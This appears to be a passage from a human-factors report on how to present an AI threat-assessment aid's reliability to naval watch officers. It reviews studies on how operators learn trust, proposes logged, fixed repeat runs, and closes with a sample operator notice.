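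Other attempts had little effect. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told people the hit rate of an aid in a flight simulation, but performance did not improve, possibly because a hit rate does not show how likely an alert is to be genuine. The comparison was fairly weak, because the uninformed group came from an earlier study.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2016) had participants read statements that described an aid's reliability correctly, too favourably or too unfavourably. Participants then ran a simulated warehouse for two or four days with the aid, which was 75% reliable. The statements made no difference to how readily people followed the aid. In Schuler's experiments, people who received reliability information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than those who did not.

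These results suggest that a stated accuracy figure matters less once people can see for themselves how often the aid is right. A watch officer seldom finds out whether the aid was right, so a wrong figure could mislead the officer for much longer.

Operators cannot tell from a reliability figure, even a correct one, which answers are wrong. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, people decided faster and were better at accepting correct advice when the aid was more reliable, but they were no better at rejecting incorrect advice.

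### Figures by type of answer or case

A single accuracy figure can badly mislead operators about a particular answer. Suppose 5,000 vessel reports include 100 genuine threats. The aid answers "threat" for 98 of them, but also for 980 of the 4,900 harmless vessels. It is right on 4,018 reports, or about 80%. Only 98 of its 1,078 "threat" answers, or one in 11, are correct, while all but two of its 3,922 "no threat" answers are. An officer who knows only the 80% figure would trust a "threat" answer far too much.

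Officers should not have to work this out for themselves. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians four diagnostic problems and asked how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The physicians got the right answer in 10% of cases when they received probabilities and in 46% when they received counts of patients. A notice should therefore use counts. But more than half the answers were wrong even with counts, so the notice should also state the result: "About 1 in 11 'threat' answers is genuine."

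This number depends on how common threats are. If they made up 10% of reports instead of 2%, and the aid's error rates for threats and for harmless vessels stayed the same, about one in three "threat" answers would be correct. The notice has to specify the conditions its figures apply to.

Accuracy figures for each type of vessel are useful if the officer can recognize the type before asking the aid and the test included enough cases of that type. If a test of 200 reports includes 20 fishing vessels and the aid is right on 12 of them, its true accuracy on fishing vessels could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%.

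### Giving operators a range

In the worked example, an officer needs the range of 71% to 89%, which covers officers' different wordings, rather than the 74% to 86% interval for the aid's average. The experiments above gave people single figures, so they provide little guidance on how well people would use a range.

Officers also can't tell from a range where they fall in it. The testers can give a personal figure to each officer who supplied one of the five wordings in the test. With 200 cases and three runs of each, that figure would be accurate to within about 5 percentage points. Other officers would have to use the range or adopt a tested wording.

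### What experience teaches operators

Hutchinson, Strickland, Farrell and Loft studied how people learn an aid's reliability by using it. Students classified vessels on a sea chart into six types, saw the aid's recommendation, and accepted or rejected it. They then learned the correct answer and estimated the chance that the aid would be right next time. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, describe three experiments of this kind, with 260 students in all. The aid's reliability changed without warning in every condition but one:

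| Experiment | Decisions | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 decisions, then 75% |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or switching between 95% and 55% every 40 decisions |
| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 decisions, then 70%, 50% or 30% for 40, then 90% again |

On average, the students' estimates moved toward the true reliability, but lagged behind and never fully reached it. The aid's most recent answers strongly influenced the estimates. *Human behavioral response to fluctuating automation reliability* (Hutchinson, Strickland and colleagues, 2022) reports on the last two experiments. A period of low reliability reduced students' later estimates even when the aid had become highly reliable again. Students were more likely to accept the aid's advice if they thought it was more reliable than they were themselves. An officer therefore needs to know both how accurate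 the aid is and how accurate officers are without it.

One of the learning models that Strickland and colleagues compare shows why recent results can mislead. It is called the delta rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 if the aid was right and 0 if it was wrong. With a learning rate of 0.1, one error lowers an estimate of the aid's reliability from 80% to 72%, and three in a row lower it to 58%. Even after long experience with an aid that is always 80% reliable, the estimate would keep fluctuating, typically by about 9 points above or below 80%.

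The students had better conditions for learning than most operators because they found out the truth after every decision. A watch officer who asks the aid about five vessels a week, and later finds out the truth about one in ten, needs 40 weeks to learn 20 outcomes. If the aid was right on 16 of those 20, its true accuracy could still be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

Those 20 vessels would not be a fair sample either. A patrol is more likely to inspect a vessel that the aid flagged as a threat, so the officer would learn about many of the aid's false alarms but few of its misses. The outcomes would also depend on how that officer words questions, so they could be a reasonable guide for that officer but would mislead a colleague who words questions differently, or the same officer writing in a hurry.

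### Noticing that an aid has become less reliable

Operators may also be slow to notice that an aid has become less reliable. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, participants inspected smartphone screens for scratches with an aid's help. They first used the aid for 60 to 100 trials to learn how reliable it was. They then checked its individual outputs over another 100 trials and pressed a "Failure" button if they thought its reliability had fallen.

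The study's fitted curves give the chance that a typical participant had reported a failure by the end of those 100 trials:

| True loss of reliability | Aid began at 75% | Aid began at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 9% |
| 5 points | 68% | 55% |
| 10 points | 91% | 94% |

With the less reliable aid, participants were quicker to report small losses, but they also reported many that had not happened. After 100 trials in the study, the loss needed for a 50% chance of a report was 2.5 points for the aid that began at 75% and 4.6 points for the one that began at 90%. The first figure is lower partly because participants were more willing to press the button with that aid.

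After 20 trials, the chance that a participant had reported a 10-point loss was about 14% for either aid. It reached 50% after about 40 trials. At the rate assumed above, a watch officer would need about 80 weeks to learn 40 outcomes, and nobody would have told the officer to look for a decline. Weekly tests with reference cases are a much better safeguard.

Changes in operators' trust may not reveal a decline in the aid's reliability. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* found no significant difference in self-reported trust between people whose aid became more reliable and people whose aid became less reliable.

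### Showing more than one answer

An aid can reveal its variability by showing the operator several answers. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) tested this in *One vs. Many* with 252 people recruited online. Participants first said which European country they thought had the most Nobel laureates in science. They then read one, two or three AI-written passages on the question, answered three comprehension questions, and rated the AI's capacity on a seven-point scale. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. The researchers edited the passages so that those with the same answer differed only in wording.

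Conflicting passages had two small effects: they lowered people's ratings of the AI by about 0.16 standard deviations and raised their comprehension scores by 0.13. The gain in comprehension appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as how many of the passages were correct, and only among people who read two passages. Conflict among three passages had no significant effect on comprehension. Lee and colleagues suggest that the extra reading may have overloaded people.

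They also counted how many participants abandoned their first answer when most or all of the passages contradicted it:

| First answer | All passages disagreed with it | Two of three passages disagreed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 18 of 19 switched | 11 of 16 switched |
| Wrong | 36 of 38 switched | 27 of 38 switched |

When all the passages agreed, about 95% of people followed them, and when one passage differed, about 70% followed the majority. The drop was about the same whether a person's first answer was right or wrong, so disagreement seems to have made people keep their own answer more often without making them better at judging when to keep it. Of the 16 people who began with the right answer, 11 still followed a wrong majority. One participant felt confident because Germany "came out twice out of the three passages".

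Lee and colleagues recommend showing one answer if a model is more than 90% accurate and two if it is less accurate. This seems too simple for a decision aid. The experiment used one factual question, which only about 20% of people in a pilot study could answer, and nothing depended on the result. Two answers also reveal little about how often the model would give each one. If they conflict, the operator cannot tell whether both are equally common or one is rare.

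Operators might also respond to conflicting advice by ignoring the aid altogether. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues had people screen X-ray images with advice from an automated aid and from what they believed was another person. Participants often disregarded both advisers.

### Showing how many runs agreed

Lee and colleagues also suggest reporting the share of outputs that support each answer. An aid could run every question five times and show "threat: 1, no threat: 4". Unlike the average figures, these counts are specific to the case in hand. But the same split can mean very different things for different aids. The table shows how often the more common answer would be right for the three 80% aids introduced earlier. Aid A never varies, Aid B varies on every case, and Aid C varies on 30 cases in 100.

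| Split between five runs | Aid A | Aid B | Aid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 80% | 99.9% | 86% |
| 4 to 1 | Never happens | 98% | 89% |
| 3 to 2 | Never happens | 80% | 67% |

Five matching answers from Aid B are almost certainly right, but from Aid A they are no more likely to be right than its answers are on average. From Aid C, they are slightly less likely to be right than the majority answer in a 4 to 1 split, because Aid C also gives five matching answers in the cases it always gets wrong. Operators therefore need to know how often the majority answer was right in the test for each split.

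Research on older aids suggests that people make only limited use of information about individual cases. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, an aid gave an estimate of its certainty with every judgment, but people combined its judgments with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people did with each other's. Sorkin and colleagues (1988) found that alarms with four levels of likelihood were better than yes-or-no alarms only when people also had a difficult tracking task, but the experiment had just six participants. The combat identification displays described above had better results, so display design may matter a great deal.

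A count of runs is at least based on something the testers can check, unlike a phrase such as "I am fairly confident" in the model's own answer. The count requires running the model at a temperature above zero.

### Asking again until the answer fits

If the software shows only one answer, an officer who doubts it may ask again, and can easily find support for what they already believed. Suppose the aid answers "hostile" in 20% of runs on a certain vessel. An officer who suspects the vessel and keeps asking until "hostile" comes up will get that answer within five tries 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). An officer who believes the vessel is harmless and keeps asking until "not hostile" comes up will get that answer within five tries 99.97% of the time (1 − 0.2⁵).

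People seem to use conflicting answers this way. One participant in Lee and colleagues' study read one passage for each country and took the passage that matched their earlier answer as a sign that the answer could be correct.

An answer that an officer finds by asking repeatedly is also weak evidence. Suppose one in ten such vessels is hostile, and the aid answers "hostile" in 80% of runs on hostile vessels and 20% of runs on harmless ones. The chance that the vessel is hostile depends on what the officer reports:

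| What the officer reports | Chance that the vessel is hostile |
|---|---|
| One run, which answered "hostile" | 31% |
| At least one "hostile" answer in five runs | 14% |
| Exactly one "hostile" answer in five runs | 0.2% |

An officer who mentions only the "hostile" answer may think it confirms the suspicion, even though the complete record shows that the vessel is almost certainly harmless. These figures assume that runs are independent and that the aid performs equally well on every vessel of each kind. If the aid is consistently wrong about some vessels, the extra runs provide less information, and the 0.2% figure is too low.

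Rewording the question can make the problem worse. The aid may answer "hostile" more often to "Is there any sign that this vessel is hostile?" than to a neutral question, and the officer may not notice that the two questions differ in meaning.

### Rules for repeated questions

Forbidding a second question would remove a useful check on an aid like Aid B. It is better for the software to repeat the question in the same way for everyone, under four rules:

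- **Fix the number of runs in advance.** The software runs every threat assessment five times, for example, before it shows any answer.
- **Show all the answers.** The officer sees how many runs gave each answer, including answers that came up only once.
- **Log every run.** The log records the complete prompt, the answer, the time and the model version, and includes any extra questions the officer asked.
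- **Require a new fact for a new question.** An officer who asks again about the same vessel enters what has changed, and the earlier answers stay on the screen.

Following the rules takes time. If an answer takes five seconds to generate, five runs take 25 seconds one after another, though they may take little more than five if the server can handle them together. Reading five 150-word assessments takes longer, more than three minutes at about 40 seconds each. The screen can save most of the reading time by showing the count and one written assessment for each different answer, with the rest available on request. Officers would also not have to compare three or more full passages, a format that did not improve comprehension in Lee and colleagues' experiment.

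When a decision must be made in less than half a minute, the buyer could allow a single run, with a separate reliability figure for single-run answers.

Officers who doubt an answer also need a better way to check it than asking again, such as looking at the radar track or calling the vessel. Schuler describes experiments by Manzey and colleagues (2014) in which people ignored far fewer alarms once they could check whether each one was genuine. But Schuler's own analysis of earlier studies found that people check less often as an aid's alerts and silences become more trustworthy. If some errors would be very serious, the buyer should require a check instead of leaving it to the officer.

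### A sample notice for operators

The notice below is for an invented aid that answers "threat" or "no threat". The aid runs each question five times, and the notice's figures describe its most common answer. Before issuing a notice like this, the buyer should have several officers read it and estimate how likely a vessel is to be a threat if the aid answers "threat". If they say 80%, the notice needs rewriting. The most important figures should also appear beside each answer, since officers may not remember the notice during a busy watch.

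| Line in the notice | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "These figures are for version 3.2. If your screen shows another version, do not use them." | A new version may make different mistakes, even if its average is better. |
| "We tested the aid on reports of single vessels during routine patrols. About 2 in 100 were genuine threats." | The figures may not apply to groups of vessels, or to a crisis in which threats are more common. |
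| "The aid was right on 80 of every 100 reports. Officers working alone were right on 74." | Officers can compare the aid with people like themselves. Both figures must come from the same cases. |
| "For individual officers, it was right on between 71 and 89 of every 100, depending on how they worded their questions. The wordings that worked best are on the back." | Officers can see that the average may not apply to them, and what they can do about it. |
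| "Only about 1 in 11 'threat' answers was a genuine threat. Check the radar track and call the vessel before you act." | The 80% does not apply to a "threat" answer. The line gives the result as a count and names a check that does not depend on the aid. |
| "The aid missed 2 of 100 genuine threats. Keep watching a vessel after a 'no threat' answer." | Misses are rare but could be disastrous, and officers may never see one in their own experience. |
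| "On fishing vessels, it was right on only 60 of every 100 reports. Make your own assessment first." | Officers can recognize a fishing vessel before they ask, so they can act on this figure. |
| "When all five runs agreed, the aid was right on 86 of every 100 reports. When they were split, it was right on 62." | Officers can see that a split calls for more checking and that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. |
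| "Ask again only if you have new facts, and enter them. The system logs every question." | This prevents officers from repeating a question until they get the answer they expected. |
| "When you learn what a vessel really was, report it, whether the aid was right or wrong." | The testers need both kinds of outcome. If officers reported only mistakes, the aid would look worse than it is. |
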